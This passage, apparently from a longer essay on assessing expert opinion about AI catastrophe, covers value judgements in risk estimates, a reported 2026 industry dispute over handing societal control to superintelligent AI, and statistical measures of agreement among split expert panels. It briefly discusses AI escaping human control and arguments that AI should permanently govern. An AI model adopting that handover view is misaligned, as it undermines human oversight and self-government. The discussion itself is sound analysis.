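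In Douglas's account, values help decide how much evidence is enough but never count as evidence themselves. An expert who raises her estimate from 3% to 10% because extinction would be terrible has clearly made a mistake. She has also made her figure unusable for Jeffrey's doctor and vet, who would count the stakes a second time.

One answer to Douglas is to report the results under each reasonable choice. The team could publish both 5% and 15% and let readers decide how to treat the doubtful cases. This works for a few choices, but ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 possible results, so someone has to decide which few are worth publishing.

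Another difficulty is that institutions often dictate the form of the advice. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly on the basis of how they have to communicate their results. For example, an IPCC author who is fairly sure that a risk is below 1%, but suspects that it could be as high as 5%, has to choose between "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) and "very unlikely" (0–10%). The first term could turn out to be false and leave readers unprepared, while the second is more likely to be true but might alarm them needlessly. She can't determine from the evidence alone which error is worse.

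### Which errors the IPCC asks authors to avoid

Mastrandrea and colleagues touch on this problem in the IPCC's 2010 guidance. They tell authors to be aware that a finding can be constructed to minimize either false positives or false negatives, and that this choice changes the information it emphasizes, but they don't say which to prefer.

An author worried about false positives might write "there is not yet enough evidence to conclude that AI systems will escape human control". A colleague worried about false negatives might write "current evidence does not rule out that AI systems will escape human control". All twenty panel members could accept both sentences, so either would earn a rating of "high agreement". But a minister who read only the first would probably be less worried than one who read only the second.

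Values also affect which findings are published. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to reserve low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern". That's sensible, because a shaky finding about extinction is more useful to a government than a shaky finding about a minor harm. But it means that somebody has already selected the findings, based on what they consider concerning, before anyone rates agreement.

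Readers also bring their own values to the ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues note evidence that people interpret likelihood words differently depending on how bad the outcome seems, so "unlikely" may convey a different probability for extinction than for a minor harm. They also suggest giving the chances of both dying and surviving, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. A report could easily state "a 3% chance of extinction and a 97% chance of avoiding it", but readers would still have to decide whether a 3% chance is acceptable.

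### The burden of proof

When the evidence is thin, much depends on which side has to prove its case. Toxicologists had this problem with dioxins. One tradition in toxicology assumes that every poison has a safe dose, while another, which grew out of radiation research, assumes that a cancer-causing agent has none. The Dow study found no significant increase in tumours at the lowest dose, but it had only 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in every hundred, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing no extra cancers among 50 rats. The result was consistent with both assumptions, so regulators who wanted to use it had to adopt one of them.

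Safety tests of AI systems have the same weakness. A model that misbehaves in one run out of a hundred has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test runs without an incident. After such a result, one expert can correctly report that the tests found no sign of danger, and another can correctly report that they haven't shown the model to be safe.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) treats danger as the default. It gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Anyone who believes this will naturally want developers to prove that a system is safe before they build it. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which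 puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts a catastrophe.

These defaults are largely beliefs about what normally happens, though they are easily mistaken for pure value judgements. An assessor can separate the two by asking for probabilities, since people who have never put a number on their belief may not know whether they disagree about facts or values. If one expert says 60% and the other 0.1%, they disagree about the facts, whatever they also think about the burden of proof. If both say 3% but one wants developers to prove safety and the other wants critics to prove danger, their remaining disagreement is about which mistake would be worse.

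### Would handing over decisions be a loss?

So far the experts have agreed that a catastrophe would be bad. But in November 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about humans handing control of society to superintelligent AI, which some of them consider a disaster and others a success. Critics call support for such a handover "handoverism".

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had helped start the argument with a lecture at Harvard in October. He urged his audience to reject a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he described it as a consensus about what is inevitable, not about what is good. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball notes that he speaks for himself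 and not for OpenAI.

His distinction matters for an agreement rating because an assessor could find high agreement that AI will end up running society and almost none on whether it should. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that an employee of a large AI lab saw no alternative to permanent rule by a benevolent AI once superintelligence exists. He said it was not the outcome he preferred, but that it was much better than everyone dying.

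Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one from February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

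An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued in public for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he does. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said he had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). Axios stood by its story.

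Rival executives took much the same position on governance. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not be okay with handing society over to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also used the words "terrible idea", and suggests that the executives may be closer in practice than their rhetoric implies. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman, gave human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

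Commentators disagree about how to take Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with his earlier public statements and calls the Axios framing uncharitable. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders support the original charge. An assessor can record the stated positions without judging whether they are sincere, and in those positions the chief executives agree that AI should not govern.

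Part of the disagreement also comes from the word "handover", which can mean letting AI drive a car or letting it run a country. But some of it is about values. Mills describes the argument for handing over control, which is that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Its supporters point to self-driving cars, which people should presumably use if they turn out to be safer. Amodei says society should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Better evidence that AI makes good decisions would strengthen the argument for handing over control but would not weaken Amodei's objection.

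People outside the companies disagree more sharply about what would be worth losing. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander as preferring to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, if people could satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned (that it reliably pursued what is good for them). She finds such a future closer to a dystopia, however comfortable, because people would no longer decide anything important. Some people go much further and would accept human extinction if something better took our place, though Teslo thinks this view is uncommon. At the other extreme, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots".

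Teslo and Alexander also disagree about a matter of fact, since Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. An assessor who classified their whole dispute as one over values would miss the part that research might help with.

### Stating the value premise

An assessor can deal with much of this by putting the forecast and the evaluation in separate sentences. She can rate agreement on the factual claim, then state the value premise that leads from it to a conclusion and show how other premises would change that conclusion. This is close to Rudner's own remedy, that scientists be precise about the value judgements they make and those they might have made.

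Suppose all twenty panel members give the same forecasts for 2100: a 3% chance that AI has caused human extinction, a 30% chance that people live comfortably but permanently under AI rule, and a 67% chance of neither. They could still disagree about the chance of "catastrophe", because whether comfortable life under permanent AI rule counts as one depends on what each person values.

| Value premise | What counts as a catastrophe | Probability |
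|---|---|---|
| Only the end of humanity is catastrophic | Extinction | 3% |
| Losing self-government for good is catastrophic, however well people live | Extinction or AI rule | 33% |
| Extinction is acceptable if something better replaces humanity | Extinction without a worthy successor | Between 0% and 3% |

The assessor should print the three forecasts with a rating of "high agreement", followed by the table. She shouldn't rate agreement on the premises in the same way. An agreement rating matters because the experts it covers know more than the reader does, but skill at training neural networks doesn't make someone an authority on whether self-government is worth having. If she wants to know how many people hold each premise, she should ask the public as well as the experts and publish the results as an opinion poll.

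This also helps with questions that mix the two from the start, such as the University College London survey's question about people's greatest worry.

The assessor can check whether a dispute is about values by asking each expert to reason from the other's value judgment. In the example of the two experts who both estimated 3%, the one who considered extinction 20 times as bad as the precautions would call the risk serious if he used his colleague's figure of 100. He would then agree with his colleague, so their disagreement is entirely about values. If experts would still reach different conclusions using the same value judgment, they also disagree about the evidence.

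This check also protects against people calling a factual dispute "a matter of values" as a polite way to end it. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might do this when others question whether its safety tests work. Because that question is factual, people who disagree about it should be able to name a result that they expect and their opponents don't.

### Words that describe and judge at once

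Facts and values are hardest to separate in the most important term, "catastrophe", which both describes an event and condemns it. Philosophers call such terms *thick*. "Cruel" is a standard example, because nobody can fully explain which acts are cruel without relying on a sense of what is bad about them.

The assessor can replace "catastrophe" with descriptions, such as "fewer than 5,000 people are alive" or "no human institution can reverse a decision made by AI systems". Experts can forecast these outcomes without judging whether they are good or bad. But she chose them because they seem bad, and left out outcomes that seem unimportant, such as AI changing the most popular colour for cars.

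Her choice can also leave out what some people care about most. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, two of the six bad outcomes were falls in typical human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. Rule by a benevolent AI government whose subjects scored 8 would not count as either outcome, although Teslo would consider it a great loss.

Other terms are hard to translate for similar reasons. The AI Impacts questions use the phrase "permanent and severe disempowerment". The assessor can define "permanent" in years, but how much disempowerment is severe depends on what people need power for. "Aligned" is just as hard to translate. An AI that does what is good for people sounds desirable by definition, but two experts could both give a 50% chance that we build one while each imagines a government the other would hate to live under.

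A list of outcomes drawn up by only one side is not neutral, even if every item is factual. The assessor should let people who disagree about values each add the outcomes they would consider disastrous, then have everyone forecast the full list. She must still use judgement in wording the items and deciding where to end the list. But readers can see whether the list omits an outcome they consider important, which is much harder to tell from a single rating for "catastrophe".

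## Measuring agreement when estimates form two groups

Once experts have forecast every outcome on the list, the assessor has to describe how far their probabilities for each one agree. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Five answer 0.1% and five answer 25%, the same split as in the panel of twenty. Most summary statistics work best when the answers gather around one value, and several are badly misleading for these ten.

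### Averages that nobody holds

The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 25% is 12.55%. It suits someone who thinks one camp is right but has no idea which, because an even chance that the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 25% amounts to a 12.55% chance of extinction.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The assessor converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability. The sceptics' odds are 1 to 999 and the worried experts' odds are 1 to 3, so the geometric mean is about 1 to 55, or 1.8%. The two averages differ by a factor of seven, and neither matches any expert's estimate.

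Very low answers affect the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. If the sceptics had said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly have moved, but the geometric mean would have dropped from 1.8% to 0.06%. A single answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine answered. This is a problem in surveys, where a 0% may only be a small probability rounded down.

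When experts split evenly into two groups, one expert switching sides can move the median sharply, although the median is usually a safe choice because a few extreme answers can't move it far. With ten answers, it is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth, which here is again 12.55%. If one sceptic joins the worried group, the fifth and sixth answers are both 25%, and so is the median. If one worried expert joins the sceptics instead, the median is 0.1%. Either switch would move the arithmetic mean by only about 2.5 percentage points.

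Weighting the experts doesn't help much either. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that equal weights often do quite well, and that weights based on accuracy on test questions usually do better. They advise against weights based on anything else, such as citations or colleagues' opinions. Nobody has test questions about human extinction, and on this panel different weights can produce any mean from 0.1% to 25%. Giving the sceptics 80% of the weight, for example, produces a mean of about 5%. Hanea and colleagues also mention an argument for not averaging at all when schools of thought give very different estimates.

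### Counting heads

Many panels count how many members accept a statement instead of averaging their estimates. As with the panel of twenty, the result depends on the statement. All ten experts accept that the risk is below 50%, but they split evenly on whether it exceeds 1%.

Medical researchers have a lot of experience with this kind of counting, mostly from Delphi studies, in which experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 of these studies. In 81%, the researchers defined consensus as a percentage of the panel, usually 70%, 75% or 80%, though thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%. With a 40% threshold on a yes-or-no question, the ten experts could reach consensus both that the risk exceeds 1% and that it doesn't. *Delphi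 Technique in Health Sciences*, which covers earlier reviews, mentions thresholds as low as 20%.

Researchers often don't set a threshold for consensus before they see their results. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, examined 100 Delphi studies. Consensus was a stated aim in 98 of them, but only 72 defined it. Researchers reported reaching consensus in 86 studies, but had specified a threshold in advance in only 42 of those. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, warn that without a preset threshold, researchers can search their results for consensus and report it selectively.

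The median threshold in Diamond and colleagues' sample was 75%. In *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention*, a panel on stroke care later adopted 75% because it was the median, treating a description of what researchers had done as a reason to do the same.

Even a fixed threshold gives different results with different rating scales. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020) asked the same 87 patients awaiting knee replacements to rate 19 treatment goals on each of three scales. With a threshold of 75%, 14 goals reached consensus on the three-point scale, 6 on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale. Raising the threshold to 80% cut the five-point total to 1 but left the nine-point total at 15.

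Some panels have added rules for special cases. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* requires more than 80% of the panel to agree and fewer than 10% to disagree strongly, so that a large majority can't hide serious opposition. On a panel of ten, one strong objector can therefore block consensus. For numerical answers, *Italian consensus on pediatric myopia* requires at least 70% to fall within a set range around the median. The ten experts' median is 12.55%, and none of their answers falls within 12 points of it, but all ten fall within 13. Widening the range from 12 points either way to 13 would therefore move the panel from no agreement to full consensus on a number that no expert gave.

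The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, used by medical panels to judge which patients should get a treatment, is better suited to divided experts because it defines disagreement separately from agreement. Panellists rate each use of a treatment from 1 (inappropriate) to 9 (appropriate). A middling median could mean that everyone has moderate views, that opinions are scattered or that the panel has split, so the method also uses the distribution of ratings. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the default rules. A panel of eight to ten disagrees if at least three members rate a use 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. It agrees if no more than two ratings fall outside the third of the scale that contains the median.

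If the ten experts used this scale to rate the statement "the risk exceeds 1%", and each camp voted at its own end, the result would correctly be disagreement. The same would be true of a seven-to-three split. But an eight-to-two split would count as agreement, so one expert's change of mind could move the result directly from disagreement to agreement.

Another version of the method measures the width of the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The panel disagrees if that width is greater than

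2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the range's midpoint from 5)

The allowance is larger when ratings lean towards one end. In *Worked example of the RAND appropriateness method*, 28 ratings have a 30th percentile of 2 and a 70th of 6. The width is 4, the midpoint is 4 and the allowance is 3.85. The width exceeds the allowance by 0.15, so the panel has no consensus. If the 70th percentile had been 5, the width would have been 3, well within the new allowance of 4.6, and the panel would have had consensus.

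### Measures of spread

Measures of spread at least avoid the need to choose a sentence. The best known is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

SD = √(Σ(x − mean)² / n)

Each of the ten experts is 12.45 points from the mean, so the standard deviation is 12.45 points. But very different panels can have the same standard deviation. On an *outlier panel*, nine experts say 0.1% and one says 41.6%. On an *even panel*, ten experts are equally spaced from 0.1% to 39.1%. The table below compares both with the original *split panel* on several measures.

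| Measure | Split panel | Outlier panel | Even panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, in points | 12.45 | 12.45 | 12.45 |
| Interquartile range, in points | 24.9 | 0 | 21.7 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Share of variance between the two best-separated groups | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Hartigan's dip | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The *interquartile range* is the width of the middle half of the answers. For a panel of ten, the assessor can subtract the median of the lowest five answers from the median of the highest five. This gives 24.9 points for the split panel, and would give the same result if the split were seven to three. At eight to two it falls to zero, the same value as for a unanimous panel. The range is also nearly the same for the split panel and the even one. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*,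 simulated Delphi panels of 6 to 50 people and found that panel size affected the interquartile range more than it affected any of the eight other measures they tested.

### Van der Eijk's coefficient

In *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales* (2001), the political scientist Cees van der Eijk published a coefficient, A, that has different values for an even spread of answers and a split between two groups. He designed it for answers in ordered categories, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A is 1 if everyone picks the same category, 0 if every category gets the same number of answers, and −1 if half the answers are in each of the two end categories.

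To calculate A, the assessor slices the bar chart of answers into horizontal layers. The bottom layer is as high as the shortest bar, so it has the same number of answers in every category. She removes it, takes the next layer from what is left, and carries on until there are no answers. Within a layer, each category is either occupied or empty, and the layer's score is

A = U × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1))

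where K is the number of categories and S is the number occupied. U is 1 if the occupied categories are next to each other. If there are gaps between them, U is lower:

U = ((K − 2)a − (K − 1)b) / ((K − 2)(a + b))

Here b is the number of ways to pick an empty category and one occupied category on each side of it, and a is the number of ways to pick an empty category and two occupied categories on the same side of it. The final score is the average of the layers' scores, weighted by the number of answers in each layer. *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (Ruedin, 2023) gives an example in which 1,000 answers on a seven-point scale, 530 of them at point five, form seven layers and score 0.61.

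The split panel has only one layer, but its score depends on how the assessor converts probabilities into categories. Here are three ways to convert them using five bands.

| Bands | Experts in each band | A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20% or more | 5, 0, 0, 0, 5 | −1 |
| Below 0.03%, 0.03–0.3%, 0.3–3%, 3–30%, 30% or more | 0, 5, 0, 5, 0 | 0.17 |
| 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–100% | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |

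With the top set of bands, a = 0 and b = 3, so U is −4/3 and A is −1, which means a perfect split. With the bottom set, the two camps fall in adjacent bands and A suggests fairly strong agreement. All three sets of bands look reasonable on a questionnaire, so an assessor should choose the bands in advance and report them alongside A.

The measure A also averages agreement and division. Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, gives 1,001 placements of Austria's Freedom Party on a left-right scale from 1 to 7. The largest group (399) put it at 7, but 159 put it at 2, and points 3 to 5 each got fewer than 80. The standard deviation is 2.12, slightly more than the 2.0 of an even spread. A is about 0.26, which indicates more agreement than an even spread. Both figures are correct, but neither shows the second peak at 2.

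Van der Eijk's coefficient is one of many such measures. Aeppli and Ruedin note in *How to Measure Agreement, Consensus, and Polarization in Ordinal Data* that researchers have solved the problem of measuring agreement several times, and they find that some of the solutions are equivalent.

### Testing for two peaks

The *bimodality coefficient* is supposed to detect two peaks directly. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give the formula as

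BC = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3)))

where n is the number of answers, g is their skewness (how lopsided they are) and k is their excess kurtosis (how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve). In a very large sample, answers divided equally between two points score 1 and an even spread scores 5/9, or about 0.56. Researchers take anything above 5/9 as a sign of two peaks.

Lopsidedness alone raises the score. An exponential distribution has a single peak at zero and a long tail to the right. Its skewness is 2 and its excess kurtosis is 6, so it scores (4 + 1)/(6 + 3), which is also 5/9. Pfister and colleagues constructed a lopsided set of 100 values with one obvious peak that scored higher than a set with two peaks. The AI Impacts survey found that answers about AI catastrophe tend to have a long tail, so this is a serious fault for anyone assessing that risk.

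The coefficient does even worse on small panels. The formula's correction for sample size lowers the split panel's score from 1 to 0.57, barely above the benchmark. A panel of eight split four to four would score 0.48 and fall below it, although no panel of eight could be more divided. The outlier panel scores 0.77, so the coefficient rates a panel with one dissenter among ten experts as more bimodal than a panel split into two equal camps.

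*Hartigan's dip test* is more reliable. It uses a graph that shows, for each probability, the share of experts who gave that answer or a lower one. For the split panel, the line jumps to 50% at 0.1% and to 100% at 25%. The test finds the one-peaked distribution whose line stays closest to this one, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two lines (*Sparse clusterability* gives the formal definition). A one-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak, so it can't match both of the panel's jumps, and the closest one still misses by 25 percentage points. The dip is therefore 0.25, the highest possible value. The outlier and even panels both have a dip of 0.05, the lowest possible for ten answers.

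The dip also comes with a significance test, which shows how often a sample from a one-peaked distribution would produce a dip at least that large. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* finds that none of the six other scores it examines has such a test. The choice of test made a large difference in the paper's data. Among 22,283 genes measured in 200 samples, the dip test found 8 with more than one peak, while another index with a recommended cut-off picked out 1,596.

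The dip test can miss two groups that really exist. In a simulation in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, it reliably detected two bell-shaped groups only when their means were at least about 2.4 standard deviations apart, even with 31,000 data points. Two equal bell curves less than two standard deviations apart merge into a single peak, so no test for peaks could find them. The estimates of rival research communities could easily be that close together.

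Round numbers cause the opposite error. Suppose 200 experts hold views spread evenly from 0% to 10%, but each rounds to the nearest 5%. About 50 will answer 0%, 100 will answer 5% and 50 will answer 10%. The dip is then about 0.125, more than three times the 0.037 needed for significance in a sample of 200, so the test result indicates several peaks. But the experts' real views have no peak, and the rounded answers have only one, at 5%. Asking for more decimal places may help a little, but people who think in round numbers will probably keep giving them.

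### Points or odds

Most of these results also depend on whether the assessor uses probabilities or log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Suppose an eleventh expert answers 5%. On the probability scale she is closer to the sceptics, since she is 4.9 percentage points from them and 20 from the worried camp. On the log-odds scale she is much closer to the worried camp, because her odds are about 53 times the sceptics', while the worried camp's odds are only about six times hers.

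The standard deviation depends just as much on the scale. A panel with five experts at 40% and five at 64.9% has the same standard deviation in percentage points as the split panel, but in log-odds the split panel's standard deviation is nearly six times as large. The bimodality coefficient of the exponential distribution falls from the benchmark of 0.56 to 0.43 if the assessor first takes logarithms of the answers.

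Percentage points suit a government that wants to know how much harm to expect, because going from 24% to 25% matters as much to it as going from 0.1% to 1.1%. Odds are better for judging how much evidence separates two people, because evidence multiplies odds. *Measures of Polarization and Diversity* (2013) proposes that attitudes are more polarized the more effort it would take to bring them into agreement. By that standard, the split panel is much more polarized than the panel at 40% and 64.9%. Moving a sceptic from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 333, whereas going from 40% to 64.9% takes a factor of only 2.8.

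### Distance and spread

The last measure in the table of three panels is the *share of variance between groups*. The assessor divides the experts into groups and calculates

share = variance of the group means / total variance

with each group weighted by its size. If the split panel's sceptics are all economists and its worried experts are all computer scientists, grouping by training gives a share of 100%. If one person in each profession sides with the other camp, the share falls to 36%, and with two in each it is only 4%. No measure that ignores who gave which answer can show this.

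However, the share doesn't depend on how far apart the groups are, so five experts at 10% and five at 10.1% would also score 100%. The share is also easy to inflate. The even panel has no camps, but if an assessor splits it at the middle, 76% of the variance will lie between the two halves.

The most useful summary is therefore a pair of numbers, the *distance between camps* and the *spread within camps*. For the split panel, the distance is 24.9 points (or a factor of 333 in odds) and the spread is zero. Some researchers divide the distance by the spread to get a single number. *Bimodal Genomic Approach Predicting Semaphorin 7A (SEMA7A) as Prognostic Biomarker*, for example, divides the distance between two group means by the larger of the two standard deviations. This ratio is useful for ranking thousands of genes, but it is undefined for this panel because the spread is zero. It also gives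 the same score to camps 20 points apart with a spread of 4 as to camps 1 point apart with a spread of 0.2, two cases that a government would want to tell apart.

The assessor should also give the size of each camp, because the outlier panel has a spread of zero as well, and a distance of 41.5 points. She should define the camps by something other than their answers, such as training or method. If she can't, she needs a benchmark for the ratio of distance to spread. Any evenly spread panel of ten gives a ratio of about 3.5 when cut in half. The even panel, for example, has a distance of 21.7 points and a spread of 6.1. If she drew the line after seeing the answers, a ratio no higher than that is no evidence of camps.

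The distance between the camps and the spread within them also stay stable when one sceptic on the split panel changes sides. The median rises from 12.55% to 25%, but the distance stays at 24.9 percentage points and the spread at zero. The camps go from five members each to four sceptics and six experts in the other camp.

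## Turning divided opinion into a published rating

Policymakers reading an IPCC summary see a sentence followed by a few words in brackets, such as "low agreement" or "medium confidence". Few will see how far apart two camps are or how much opinion varies within each. Even when an assessor has measured a split carefully, the published rating can fail to show it.

### When to withhold a confidence level

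Mastrandrea and colleagues let IPCC authors use more precise language the more they know about a quantity.

| What authors know | What they may publish |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement ratings, without a confidence level |
| Its direction but not its size | Confidence if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, also for any assumption that matters a lot |
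| A range | Likelihood if possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability | Likelihood, provided confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, on the same condition |

The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 belongs in the top row. Nobody understands well how it would happen, and experts who answer 0.1% and 25% disagree even on the order of magnitude. An assessor who followed the IPCC's rules would publish something like "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no further rating. She would also have to explain the governing factors and key indicators, so readers should at least learn what the dispute is about.

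The bottom row lets authors take a distribution from a formal survey of experts. The AI Impacts survey produced one from the answers of thousands of researchers, but it shows how opinion is spread rather than how likely each outcome is, and hardly anyone would have high confidence in it as a forecast.

Whether authors give a confidence level also depends on the pair of ratings. If agreement is high and evidence robust, they give a confidence level or a probability. If only one has the top rating, they do so when possible and otherwise print the pair. If agreement is low and evidence limited, they always print the pair. Mastrandrea and colleagues give no instruction for the other three of the grid's nine combinations, which are medium agreement with limited evidence, low agreement with medium evidence, and medium ratings on both. A divided field could easily receive one of these three pairs.

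Under IPCC guidance, authors should not use "about as likely as not", the official term for 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. If five experts on a panel think the risk of extinction exceeds 1% and five think it doesn't, using the phrase to report the even split would lead readers to think that someone had estimated a probability near one half.

Omitting the confidence level can also mislead readers. When an IPCC finding gives only a likelihood, they are supposed to assume that confidence is high or very high. If an assessor published "AI catastrophe is unlikely" on its own because she had no confidence level to give, readers would wrongly conclude that she was reporting strong support for it. An assessor who doesn't give a confidence level therefore has to leave out the likelihood as well.

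### What IPCC authors actually do

Kause and colleagues tested how IPCC authors turn ratings of evidence and agreement into a confidence level. In 2018, they emailed an online survey to people working on the sixth assessment report and its accompanying special reports. The survey drew 346 people, who could skip questions, and nearly half did not give their discipline. For seven of the nine possible combinations of ratings, respondents were asked to pick a confidence level from very low to very high or choose "I would not use a confidence statement".

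Their confidence rose with the ratings of both evidence and agreement, but evidence had slightly more influence. Agreement made more difference when the evidence was robust. Kause and colleagues suggest that evidence may have counted for more because the IPCC's guidance explains how to evaluate it but offers much less on agreement. If the same pattern held for AI catastrophe, where the evidence is thin, authors might choose a fairly low confidence level regardless of how they rated agreement.

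When evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% of survey respondents gave no confidence level, compared with 3% when evidence was robust and agreement was high. The IPCC's rules allow either choice when agreement is low but evidence is robust, because authors only have to assign confidence to such a finding "when possible". The responses for limited evidence and low agreement are more worrying. The rules call for reporting those two ratings alone, but only 12% of respondents gave no confidence level, so about seven in eight went against the guidance. Some may have picked a level simply because the survey asked for one, but an AI assessment that copied the IPCC's rules still could not assume that its authors would follow them.

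The survey left out "medium evidence, low agreement" and "low evidence, medium agreement" because IPCC reports use them less often. They are also two of the three combinations for which the guidance gives no rule, so it remains unclear what authors do in those cases.

A few respondents disliked the whole procedure. One reported using only the evidence and agreement ratings, because they could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement". Another, writing about the social sciences, asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" With AI, too, a sceptic who trusts historical base rates and a worried researcher who trusts arguments about goal-seeking machines disagree partly about which approach to believe, and a confidence level cannot show that disagreement.

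### Labels that admit a split

Before 2010, the IPCC had a label, "competing explanations", for findings on which experts were divided. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider's 2000 guidance for the third assessment report sorted findings into four categories by amount of evidence and level of agreement. A commentary on that report from the Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, lists the labels as "well established", "established-but-incomplete", "competing explanations" and "speculative". IPBES, which assesses research on biodiversity much as the IPCC does for climate, later adopted a similar scheme with two labels changed.

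| Evidence | Agreement | Moss and Schneider | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much | High | Well established | Well established |
| Little | High | Established but incomplete | Established but incomplete |
| Much | Low | Competing explanations | Unresolved |
| Little | Low | Speculative | Inconclusive |

"Competing explanations" describes a split panel much better than "low agreement" does, because the reader learns that there are at least two accounts, each with some support, and can ask what they are. "Unresolved" is vaguer, since it could describe a field with two camps or one with twenty scattered opinions, but it at least suggests that people have looked into the question.

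Neither label can be used for AI catastrophe, because both require plenty of evidence. Moss and Schneider's scheme would label the risk "speculative", since there is little evidence and low agreement, and many readers will take that word as a reason to ignore the risk. Using it would therefore favour the sceptics in the dispute the rating was meant to report. "Inconclusive" is fairer, but it still hides the difference between experts who have no idea and experts who have firm but opposite views.

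### Showing every expert

An assessor can avoid labels by publishing each expert's judgement separately. In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed sixteen leading American climate scientists and asked each for probability distributions for several quantities, including how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They drew the sixteen distributions side by side. Most overlapped a good deal, but one expert gave a narrow range close to zero. Readers could see that only one expert held this view, that he was very sure of it, and that the others expected much more warming.

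An average of the sixteen would have hidden all of this. Keith argued in 1996 that experts' judgements should seldom be combined when they differ because the experts have different models of how the world works. The share of experts who hold a view is also not the probability that the view is right. If seven in ten experts think that the risk of extinction exceeds 1%, that doesn't mean they have a 70% chance of being right, since all seven may have learned the same argument from the same teacher.

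Keith preferred to work out what each view implies for the decision, much as Karger recommends for the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. If the views imply different policies, a combined figure hides that from the decision maker, who needs to know it. Suppose a government is considering a safety test that is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above 0.01%. Both camps' estimates justify the test, so the government can go ahead. But if a far more expensive measure is worthwhile only above 5%, the decision depends on which experts the government relies on.

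A page has room to chart sixteen experts' distributions individually, but not several thousand survey answers, and a summary for policymakers may have space for only one line. Such charts also require distributions, and experts on AI catastrophe mostly give a single number. Asking for a range as well would show whether someone who answers 0.1% would be astonished by 5% or only mildly surprised.

### Wider ranges at higher confidence

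*Climate Change Assessments* by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill offers a more formal way to publish a divided judgement. Its model separates confidence from probability and lets authors describe the same event at several levels of confidence.

Assessors start with all the probability distributions that someone might reasonably hold. They put the most plausible ones in a small set, then add the next most plausible to make a larger set, and so on. They assign higher confidence to larger sets. To report the probability of an event, they give the lowest and highest values from the distributions in the set.

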